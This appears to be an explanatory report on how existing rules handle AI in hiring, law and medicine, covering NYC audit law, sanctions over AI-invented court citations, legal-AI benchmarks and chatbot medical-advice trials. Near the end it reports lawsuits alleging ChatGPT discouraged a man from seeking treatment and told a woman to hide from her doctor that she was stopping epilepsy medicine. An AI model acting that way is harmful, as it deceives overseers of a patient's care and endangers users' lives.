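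In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents as a job applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. An employer with no posted audit might be breaking the law, might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool didn't count, so the researchers did not conclude that the remaining employers, about 95 percent, had broken the law.

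That last possibility arises because the city's law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight is outside the law. Nobody else can see how the recruiters use the score, and the employer doesn't have to record or publish its reasoning.

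Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may also explain this, since a firm with a bad result has a strong incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. The published audits are therefore poor evidence that hiring tools in general are fair.

The city did little to find out more. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints about such tools in roughly two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

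Relying on complaints was always likely to fail, because candidates who receive no notice don't know they have anything to complain about. Colorado's act has the same weakness. Its lower threshold gives employers less room to argue that a tool isn't covered, but they will still decide this privately, and no public register will show which employers decided they were exempt.

### Texas and intent

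The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, by contrast, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group or to encourage suicide, violence or crime. A disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group, is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate. Giovanni Capriglione introduced the bill after his broader and much longer one, HB 1709, ran into opposition. It became law in June 2025 and took effect in January 2026.

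This rule regulates conduct, and whether it applies depends on state of mind. An employer doesn't need to work out whether its software materially influences anything, and posting a vacancy on social media creates no paperwork. Polis's complaint about the 2024 Colorado act doesn't apply to it either. Penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation that the firm can't correct.

But bias in hiring software seldom requires intent. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The tool had learned from ten years of applications, most of them from men. If Amazon had used the tool in Texas without noticing the problem, the new act would not have applied. Federal law on disparate impact would have, though President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to make enforcing it a low priority.

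Intent is also hard to prove without access to a company's internal records. The Texas attorney general can demand information about a system after receiving a complaint, but the act doesn't require private employers to tell applicants that they use AI. An applicant in Houston whose CV a chatbot had marked down for her ethnicity would be less likely to find out than one in Denver, and if nobody at the firm had intended it, there would be no violation of the act for her to report.

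## Lawyers who file AI-invented citations

Lawyers work under conduct rules far older than the Texas act. Most of these rules don't depend on intent, so a careless lawyer can break them. Since 2023 courts have applied them to hundreds of lawyers who filed documents citing decisions that an AI tool had invented. Few AI statutes have been enforced nearly as often.

American and English courts decide cases partly by following earlier decisions, so a lawyer who cites a decision that doesn't exist is asking the judge to apply made-up law.

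### The duties that already applied

Each US state regulates its own lawyers, mostly through rules modelled on those of the American Bar Association (ABA). Four duties matter most when lawyers use AI. Competence means having the knowledge and taking the care that the work requires. Confidentiality means keeping a client's information private unless the client agrees to share it. Candour means not making false statements to the court, and correcting any already made. Supervision requires senior lawyers to take reasonable steps to ensure that colleagues and assistants follow the rules too.

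UNC Law Library's *ABA Formal Opinion 512* reports that the ABA published an opinion in July 2024 applying these duties to generative AI. The opinion creates no new duties and doesn't bind state regulators. Under it, a competent lawyer should understand roughly what a tool can and can't do, and check what it produces. How much checking is needed depends on "the GAI tool and the specific task", as quoted in a guide for law firms by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. A tool that learns from its users' input could reveal one client's secrets to someone else, so the lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering them. The duty of candour requires the lawyer to look for invented citations before filing, and the duty of supervision requires a firm's managers to set a clear policy on AI.

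All of this applies whichever tool the lawyer used. In United States v. Farris, which a federal appeals court decided in April 2026, the lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, a product for lawyers from the owner of the legal database Westlaw. According to Vaquill, the court warned that even a reputable legal publisher's product can give lawyers false material.

English judges reached the same position in the High Court's *Ayinde -v- London Borough of Haringey, and Al-Haroun -v- Qatar National Bank* (2025), which dealt with two cases. In one, a barrister working with Haringey Law Centre had cited five non-existent decisions in a homeless man's claim against his local council. Mr Justice Ritchie had ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each two months earlier, in the High Court's *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). The barrister denied using AI. In the other,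 a solicitor acting in a claim for about £89 million against a bank had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI. Eighteen of the 45 decisions cited didn't exist.

The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources before relying on them, and that lawyers who rely on somebody else's research have the same duty. The solicitor in the bank case was therefore responsible for the errors of a tool he had not used. The judges listed penalties ranging from a public rebuke to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. They thought the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings but didn't start them, partly because she was very junior and her supervision was in question. They referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators. They added that guidance alone was not enough, and that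 the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had to take practical measures.

### One case from filing to sanction

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, whose firm had a limited research subscription, asked ChatGPT for decisions that would help. At least six of the decisions it supplied were invented, according to Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. A colleague signed the document citing them and filed it on 1 March 2023 without checking the decisions.

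Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find several of the decisions. Judge Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed what looked like the text of the decisions instead of admitting the problem. That text also came from ChatGPT and contained more false citations.

In June, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He found bad faith in their "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". He also made them write to their client and to each judge whom ChatGPT had named as an author of an invented opinion. On the same day he dismissed Mata's claim because it was filed too late.

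The conduct rule worked well in letting the court identify who was responsible within four months, including a lawyer who had never used the chatbot, without having to find out how ChatGPT worked or classify it. But by then the other side and the judge had spent time searching for decisions that didn't exist. The mistake also spread after Castel attached one invented decision to his judgment as an example. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and its main rival, Lexis, at first loaded the decision's full text into their databases, with links to other fake cases. They removed it within days.

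### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. A listed case may have ended with only a warning.

In January, Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) reported a total of 719 incidents. By late November the total had more than tripled to 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

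Vaquill downloaded the data on 12 October and counted 1,492 US entries. Of these, 885 (59 percent) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39 percent) involved lawyers. Most of the rest involved experts, prosecutors and judges. US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine and a half months of 2026.

The number of new cases has begun to fall, however. Charlotin's database lists 462 decisions from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth by late November. Part of the fall will probably disappear, because he keeps finding older decisions. The total grew by 150 between 10 October and Robert's article, but only 117 decisions date from October or later, so at least 33 of the additions were older. Courts also rule weeks or months after a filing, so the figures reflect filings from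 earlier in the year.

### Do sanctions deter?

A judge in Indiana wrote in February 2025 that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) quote this remark in *Who Checks the Citations?* and agree that sanctions have not solved the problem, pointing to the growing number of cases.

The growing number of filings with invented citations doesn't prove that sanctions fail. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 documents drafted with AI in one year, and 20 contain invented decisions. The next year they file 10,000, and 50 contain them. The count more than doubles, but the error rate falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Sanctions might cause such an improvement, but nobody can calculate the real rate without knowing how many filings AI helped to write. Opponents and judges have also learned to look for invented citations, which raises the count even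 if lawyers behave no worse.

The count is more useful as a minimum because, as UNC Law Library notes, it includes only people who got caught and whose courts wrote about it. It shows that the problem is widespread and that more than three years of publicity since Mata v. Avianca have not ended it. Charlotin thinks the number is small "all things considered" and attributes the recent fall mainly to better AI tools. If he is right about the cause, the fall is not evidence of deterrence either.

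Professional discipline threatens lawyers but not people who represent themselves, so if it worked well, lawyers' share of new cases might shrink. That share barely fell, from about 40 percent of US cases in June, according to UNC Law Library, to 39 percent in October. This is weak evidence, since lawyers may have taken up AI faster than other people over the same months.

The penalties are modest. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, Vaquill found 116 that recorded a professional sanction and 158 that recorded a payment. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. A lawyer who expects to save hours on every document and thinks an error is unlikely to be discovered has little financial reason to check more carefully, though the embarrassment may matter more than the money.

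Judges also tend to punish lawyers more for concealing the mistake than for making it. In Fletcher v. Experian, in February 2026, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient had she been more forthcoming. In June another appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them for six months, and said an early admission might have reduced the penalty. This gives lawyers a strong reason to admit the error when somebody challenges a citation, but a weaker reason to check the citation before filing.

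A good policy doesn't guarantee careful work either. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. After learning that quotations in his filing were false, he deleted the quotation marks but didn't correct what the filing said about the decisions. His firm had written an AI policy and trained over 200 staff. The court made him pay $2,500 himself and didn't penalise the firm, which seems a sensible use of the supervision duty.

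Some courts and regulators now want lawyers to state explicitly that they have checked their citations. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court changed its rules so that filers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurately cited. California's state bar and Texas have proposed similar duties, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). Such rules make it hard for a lawyer to plead ignorance, but a lawyer who doesn't check citations may also be willing to sign a false statement that he did.

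### How often the tools are wrong

Legal publishers have sold AI research products as a solution to invented citations. These products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a database for relevant documents and a language model then writes an answer from them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that kind of claim. They wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered their plan before collecting results, so that they couldn't adjust it to suit the answers. They put the questions to GPT-4 and three commercial products, then checked every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it.

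The commercial products did better than GPT-4 but hallucinated on between 17 and 33 percent of the questions. Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent accurately, and Westlaw's product answered 42 percent accurately. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a nonexistent judge, "Luther A. Wilgarten", it supplied a case with a citation and a date. A link to a real document is not enough, because the document may not support the claim. Charlotin has since tracked the vendors' advertising, and beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports that most vendors overclaimed and later backed away, at least implicitly.

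*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a newer test from Stanford, used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 states. The correct answers came from a survey that government lawyers spend more than six months compiling. Westlaw's survey tool was right 58 percent of the time and Lexis's 64 percent, while answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50 percent. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" 596 times when the lawyers' survey listed no such law, while Lexis's found only 29 percent of the laws that did exist.

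This test is less damning than it looks because Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the context, and because some of the official answers were wrong. When the researchers corrected for those errors, the accuracy of STARA, a tool some of them had helped build, rose from 83 to 92 percent, but they didn't make the same correction for the commercial tools.

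Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) is much more favourable to AI. Four AI products and practising lawyers working without generative AI answered 200 research questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent and the lawyers 69. ChatGPT was right about 80 percent of the time, the same as the average for the specialist products. But vendors chose whether to take part and could withdraw before publication, so weaker products may be missing.

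The AI products may thus beat an average lawyer on research questions and still get about one answer in five wrong. They are accurate enough to win a busy lawyer's confidence but wrong often enough to cause trouble, which is awkward for a rule that relies on lawyers to check the answers. All these results predate the newest models. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) observes that researchers produce such evaluations slowly and measure different things, so the numbers don't form a trend.

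### What happens when people use them

Lawyers accept the risk because AI makes them faster. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4, then graded the work without knowing who had used it. GPT-4 improved the quality of the students' work only slightly and inconsistently but made them much faster.

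Daniel Schwarcz and Sam Manning then led a trial of two newer tools with 127 students, described in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. The tools were Vincent AI, a legal product that uses RAG, and o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Each student did two tasks with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two with neither, according to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025). The tools improved the work on four of the six tasks and saved time on nearly all of them, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025).

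Students using Vincent had about as many hallucinations in their work as students without AI, while o1-preview improved the analysis but added new hallucinations, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026). This favours tools that, like Vincent, work from real documents. It is also a reason not to leave the choice of tool entirely to the lawyer, since a rule based only on conduct treats both tools alike until something goes wrong.

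The trials are less informative about checking, because students in an experiment have no clients waiting and no judge to mislead. Liu and colleagues found that lawyers caught by courts often say they didn't have time. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) studied AI on Indian law and found that the models were overconfident and that students relied on them too much. It argues that human review of the output alone is not enough.

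Software can do part of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from real court documents and had AI models look for them. GPT-5, with access to search tools, found 84 percent of the errors, but its F1 score was 0.55, which implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. In a summary of the work, *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, they report that it caught every citation of a non-existent case. A person still needs to read the decision to catch subtler errors, such as real cases that don't support the point.

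### People without a lawyer

Suppose the applicant in the Denver version of the example sues the manager's firm for discrimination, and a chatbot invents a court decision to support her claim. If her lawyer files it, the lawyer has broken professional rules and may face a regulator as well as the judge. If she files it herself, no professional rule binds her, but federal court rules still require anyone who signs a filing, lawyer or not, to make reasonable inquiries first. In one Maine case in the database, the court dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and ordered payment of the other side's costs. In an Australian case, the court dismissed the appeal and imposed no penalty.

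She would probably use a free model, which makes invented citations more likely. Liu and colleagues gave 92 prompts for legal documents to eight generations of the default free ChatGPT model and checked more than 8,000 citations. GPT-3.5 invented about a quarter of its citations. The best version of GPT-4o, from 2024, invented only 1.23 percent, but the rate rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

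Checking citations is also harder for people without a lawyer. Many US decisions are available only through expensive subscriptions, whereas Canada has a free national database, so its courts can fairly expect anyone to look up a case. Curl and Rozenshtein propose that a rule should fall on the actor best placed to prevent the harm. By that test, the lawyer is a good choice when there is one, but when a person uses a free chatbot without a lawyer, the company running the chatbot is probably better placed. The company could look up every citation before displaying it, as Liu and colleagues recommend, but professional conduct rules don't require it to.

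Most US states forbid people who aren't lawyers to practise law, which includes applying the law to someone's particular situation. This old rule might apply to companies that make AI tools. In Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI, an insurer argues that ChatGPT practised law when it advised a claimant and drafted dozens of her court filings. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT cannot practise law because it is a tool, not a person.

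Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, measured how often chatbots give legal advice that the rule reserves for lawyers. They turned 65 court cases about unlicensed advice, on matters such as immigration and foreclosure, into conversations and ran them through 23 models. Software classified 58.4 percent of the 26,910 responses as reserved advice. Newer models generally gave more of it and referred people to lawyers less often. Claude Haiku 4.5, released while Anthropic's published principles treated legal advice as a hazard, gave far less than Claude Fable 5, released after Anthropic had dropped that restriction.

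Four lawyers also read a sample of the conversations. They emphasised that the chatbots didn't ask for essential facts, which in immigration cases could lead people to take steps that expose them to deportation. This may explain why chatbots look so much better in Vals AI's test, where lawyers wrote the questions and included the relevant details. People with no legal training often don't know which details matter.

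Enforcing the rule against chatbots would protect these people from bad advice, but it would take away the only advice many of them can afford. Self-represented cases in federal civil courts have risen by more than 50 percent since ChatGPT appeared, and Escher and colleagues cite evidence that people who draft court documents with AI get worse results. That could be because the AI misleads them or because people with weak cases are more likely to use it. If OpenAI wins its argument, people in the applicant's position will have no professional to hold responsible, but if the insurer wins, a rule about lawyers' conduct will limit what general-purpose models may tell the public.

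Legislators have dealt with this problem before. In 1999 a federal court in Texas found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for writing wills and similar documents, was practising law. The Texas legislature then amended the law to exempt software that carried a disclaimer.

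## General chatbots used for medical advice

What a company says about its product can also decide whether medical rules apply. In both the United States and the EU, software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating a disease. A company therefore has to comply with device law before selling an app for recognising heart attacks, but not before offering a chatbot for general information, even if the chatbot answers the same questions.

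OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. The company's figure probably includes people who only wanted a diet or an exercise plan. KFF, a US health research organisation, found in a 2024 survey that about one in six American adults consulted AI chatbots for health information at least once a month.

With this many users, even a low error rate can hurt a lot of people. If one in a thousand of those 230 million people had an emergency in a given week, and ChatGPT failed to recognise a tenth of the emergencies, it would miss 23,000 that week. It could also help a lot of people even if only a small share of users benefited.

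### Wellness products and tools for doctors

US law defines a device partly as a product "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, can infer a maker's intention from the product's design and marketing, so a disclaimer isn't conclusive. But in 2016 Congress excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle from the definition, along with some software that advises health professionals.

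The FDA revised its non-binding guidance on both kinds of software on 6 January 2026. Commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) describes it as unusual that the FDA made such changes without asking for public comment. But the changes to the guidance on professional software were fairly modest, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

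Under *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA doesn't intend to examine low-risk wellness products, even to find out whether they are devices. A company can stay within the policy if it says that its app tracks sleep and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety, but not if it says that the app treats an anxiety disorder.

Under the FDA's policy, a product is low-risk if it doesn't pierce the skin, isn't an implant and doesn't use a technology, such as a laser, that could hurt people without special controls. The agency's examples of risky products include sunlamps and brain stimulators, and none involves wrong information. The FDA says that being covered by the policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective.

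A general chatbot, however, doesn't fit this policy well. A wellness product can suggest that a user see a professional, but it can't name a disease or recommend a treatment. Chatbots routinely name diseases, and the FDA looks at what a product does as well as how the company advertises it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the guidance doesn't specifically address AI.

The other exemption is for software that advises professionals. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces, and it must work from medical information such as symptoms or test results. It must also support a professional's judgement without replacing it, and show the basis for its advice so that the professional can check it.

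Software that advises patients can't use this exemption, and the FDA writes that such software meets the definition of a device. Software for urgent decisions can't use it either, even if the user is a doctor, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the reasoning. The manager's question about her chest pain has both features, since she is a patient and the decision may be urgent. Here is how US law treats some products that might deal with her heart:

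| Product | Position under US device law |
|---|---|
| Tracker that encourages exercise to lower the risk of heart disease | Wellness product that the FDA doesn't intend to examine |
| Software that gives a doctor a patient's long-term heart risk, based on blood pressure, smoking and similar facts | The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules |
| Software that warns a doctor of a heart attack in the next 24 hours | Device |
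| App that a company sells to patients for judging chest pain | Device |
| General chatbot that answers a question about chest pain | No review, unless the FDA shows that the maker intends a medical use |

A general chatbot may well give a patient the same answer as a medical app, but only the app's maker has said what its product is for.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health the day after the FDA issued its guidance. Users can connect their medical records and ask about their test results, though OpenAI says the product isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. That claim is believable when a user wants help understanding a doctor's letter, but less so when a user describes new symptoms and asks what to do.

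The FDA has not decided how to treat general chatbots used for medical advice. According to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026), the agency plans to develop a policy on generative AI in medical devices and has received hundreds of comments.

### Intended purpose in Europe

European device law has a similar gap. According to the Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Qualification of medical devices*, a regulator should decide whether something is a device from the purpose its manufacturer states. For software, the result depends almost entirely on what the company claims the software does, not on how it works, as the consultancy OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026) explains. The main guidance for software is the *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), which the MDCG, a group of national representatives,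 revised in June 2025. It isn't legally binding.

A chatbot that falls outside medical device law also cannot be classed as high-risk through the AI Act's product route. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes systems for emergency patient triage (deciding who needs care first), but the dispute over vague advertising applies there too.

The law firm DORDA's *Regulatory Boundaries in the Age of Health AI* proposes a broader test, under which a chatbot that performs even partly like a medical device is regulated as one. The test would depend on how specific and personal the advice is, how likely the user is to act on it, and whether a mistake could do real harm. The answer about chest pain would almost certainly meet this test.

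People at a February 2026 workshop held by the MHRA, the UK's device regulator, reached a similar view. They thought that a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was not enough, and that a product's actual functions and risks should decide whether it is a device. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which reports these views, is not a statement of MHRA policy.

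They also suggested that "You have this disease" is medical advice and "You may have this disease" is not, because the second leaves the decision to the user. This distinction seems too easy to exploit. If a chatbot tells the manager that she *may* have indigestion, she may still stay at home with a heart attack.

Workshop participants also said that a company that limits its health app to what it has tested may lose users to general chatbots that answer anything. They therefore recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. Companies with regulated products would gain from this, and two health companies provided the workshop's case studies. The change would also remove advice that some people have no other way to get. But the complaint is fair, since the current rules put a heavier burden on the more careful company.

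In October, US and British regulators discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

### The Oxford trial

Any case for stricter rules depends partly on whether chatbots give people good medical advice. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a large randomised trial. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

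The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using those models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2 percent. The control group chose the right action just as often as these users and named relevant conditions more often.

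A model working alone named a relevant condition in about 95 of 100 cases. Transcripts show that in conversation with a person, it mentioned one in about 69, and the person included one in the final answer in fewer than 35.

Part of the loss came from what people typed. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the first message left out important information. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. Doctors learn to ask for the missing details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

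The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34 percent of these were correct. People were hardly better at picking the correct ones, which made up 38.7 percent of the conditions in their final answers.

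Bean and colleagues' trial found that people were better at naming a condition with online searches or their own judgement than with chatbots, but it found no significant difference on the more important question of what to do. All four groups did badly on that question and tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The paper's summary concludes more broadly that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement.

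The trial has other limits. Participants were paid £2.25 to read about invented patients, and were not frightened or in pain themselves. The scenarios covered common conditions. The data come from autumn 2024, so the models are now very old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but leave open whether their users will do better.

### What testing the model leaves out

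The researchers also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these results. They gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a standard set of medical exam questions. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80 percent on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20 percent of the people using it gave the right answer.

The researchers then replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients chose the right action 57.3 percent of the time. Their results for each scenario only weakly predicted those of real people, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. The simulated patients were also too consistent. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

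This is a problem for any rule that judges risk by testing the model alone. Even Narayanan and Kapoor made an exception for flawed medical advice, but the Oxford trial suggests that studying the model is not enough there. A developer could evaluate its model thoroughly, as the EU requires above its compute threshold, report excellent medical knowledge, and still not know whether its users would be any safer. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real people before release.

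### How well chatbots judge urgency

Doctors at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health soon after its launch and published the results in Nature Medicine in February 2026. They wrote 60 scenarios and varied each in 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who played down the symptoms, which gave 960 answers. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of the emergencies. It recognised classic emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication, to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice tended to be less urgent if a relative played down the symptoms.

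*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure in the assessment of consumer health AI* (2026) challenges that result. The Mount Sinai team made the chatbot choose one of four letters and discouraged it from asking questions, which is not how patients use a chatbot. The new study gave 17 scenarios to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All five recognised diabetic ketoacidosis every time. When the researchers wrote as a patient would and let the models answer freely, accuracy on asthma rose from 48 to 80 percent. But overall accuracy rose by only 6.4 percentage points, so the format probably doesn't explain all the triage failures.

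A test of the model can therefore make a chatbot look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Neither study used real patients or covered the models available in late 2026.

The best evidence of benefit comes from clinics. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied 39,849 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI tool checking their decisions made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no significant difference in how many patients later felt better, and OpenAI had an interest in the result.

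For patients acting alone, the evidence of benefit is mostly anecdotal. In one widely reported case, ChatGPT identified the cause of a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed to. Such stories show that this can happen but not how often, because newspapers rarely report routine cases.

### Rules about who may offer care

Some US states have made rules that apply whether or not software counts as a medical device. The best known, Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025, forbids anyone to offer or advertise therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional provides it. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

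The act also limits how therapists can use AI. They can use it for administrative work such as scheduling, and for supporting work such as preparing notes, though they need the client's consent to record or transcribe a session for this. They can't let AI make therapeutic decisions, talk to clients as a therapist would or detect clients' emotions. AI can draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it.

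Illinois combines a task rule with a conduct rule. Offering AI therapy is illegal no matter how small the model is, and the therapist remains responsible for whatever the AI contributes. This leaves less room for confusion than device law does, at least for companies that openly sell AI therapists.

General chatbots are harder to classify. The act exempts self-help materials that don't "purport to offer therapy", so the label matters again, and a company whose chatbot discusses depression every day can argue that it offers only information. The act also covers only mental and behavioural health, so it wouldn't apply to advice about the manager's chest pain.

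Nevada passed a similar law in 2025 that forbids AI companies from claiming that their systems can provide professional mental health care. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. California's rule, which also covers physical health, should stop a chatbot from posing as a doctor, but a chatbot that openly calls itself an AI can give the same advice as before.

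The EU has added a duty based on a service's size. On 31 August 2026 it brought ChatGPT under the stricter rules of its Digital Services Act, which apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has four months to comply and must assess and reduce risks that include harm to users' well-being, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

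But Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the EU's designation of ChatGPT as a search engine covers the part that retrieves information, not the part that converses. If the manager's chatbot searched the web before replying, the duty would presumably cover its answer, but it might not if the chatbot replied from what it had learned in training.

### Lawsuits over chatbot advice

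When no rule applies in advance, injured people can still sue. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. He says ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that nearly killed him. He accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence, and the company replies that ChatGPT isn't meant to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. The chatbot allegedly told him, "God did not design your body to endlessly fail", according to Jezebel's *OpenAI Faces Its First Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Offering Near-Deadly Medical Advice*.

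In another case, a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle died after she stopped taking her epilepsy medicine. Her parents say she was following a plan from ChatGPT, which told her to hide it from her doctor and to continue even when she had seizures. OpenAI answers that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention (גואטה, 2026, *אל תספרי לרופא* ["Don't tell the doctor"]). A third lawsuit claims that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment, which ended in a crisis (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

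The courts have yet to test these allegations. Like the insurer's case over ChatGPT's legal advice, the claim about unlicensed practice raises the question of whether a tool can practise a profession. If it can't, the plaintiffs have to show that the company practises through it.

Product liability may be a better route than device regulation. American courts generally consider how a maker could reasonably have foreseen people using its product, whereas device law depends on the use the maker intended. A disclaimer that avoids FDA regulation might therefore not protect OpenAI in court, since the company counts 230 million people a week asking about health and could hardly claim that it didn't foresee the use.

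Courts may treat a chatbot's design differently from what it says. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with her lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. A claim about bad medical advice could be of either kind.

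Plaintiffs also have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. Defendants can cite the Oxford trial, in which people without a chatbot also underestimated urgency. But the trial measured averages, so it can't show what Winters would have done without a chatbot. A transcript in which a chatbot argues against seeing a doctor would be strong evidence of causation.

### The doctor and the patient

Suppose the manager's doctor puts her symptoms into the same chatbot. The doctor must use reasonable skill, which would include examining her or sending her to hospital, and must keep her information confidential. If the chatbot is wrong and the doctor carelessly repeats the error, she can sue the doctor or complain to a medical regulator. When she asks the chatbot herself, nobody in the conversation has these duties.

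The FDA's exemption for professional software relies on this difference. Regulators can reasonably check software less strictly if a trained person checks its advice. But doctors are imperfect checkers. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone.

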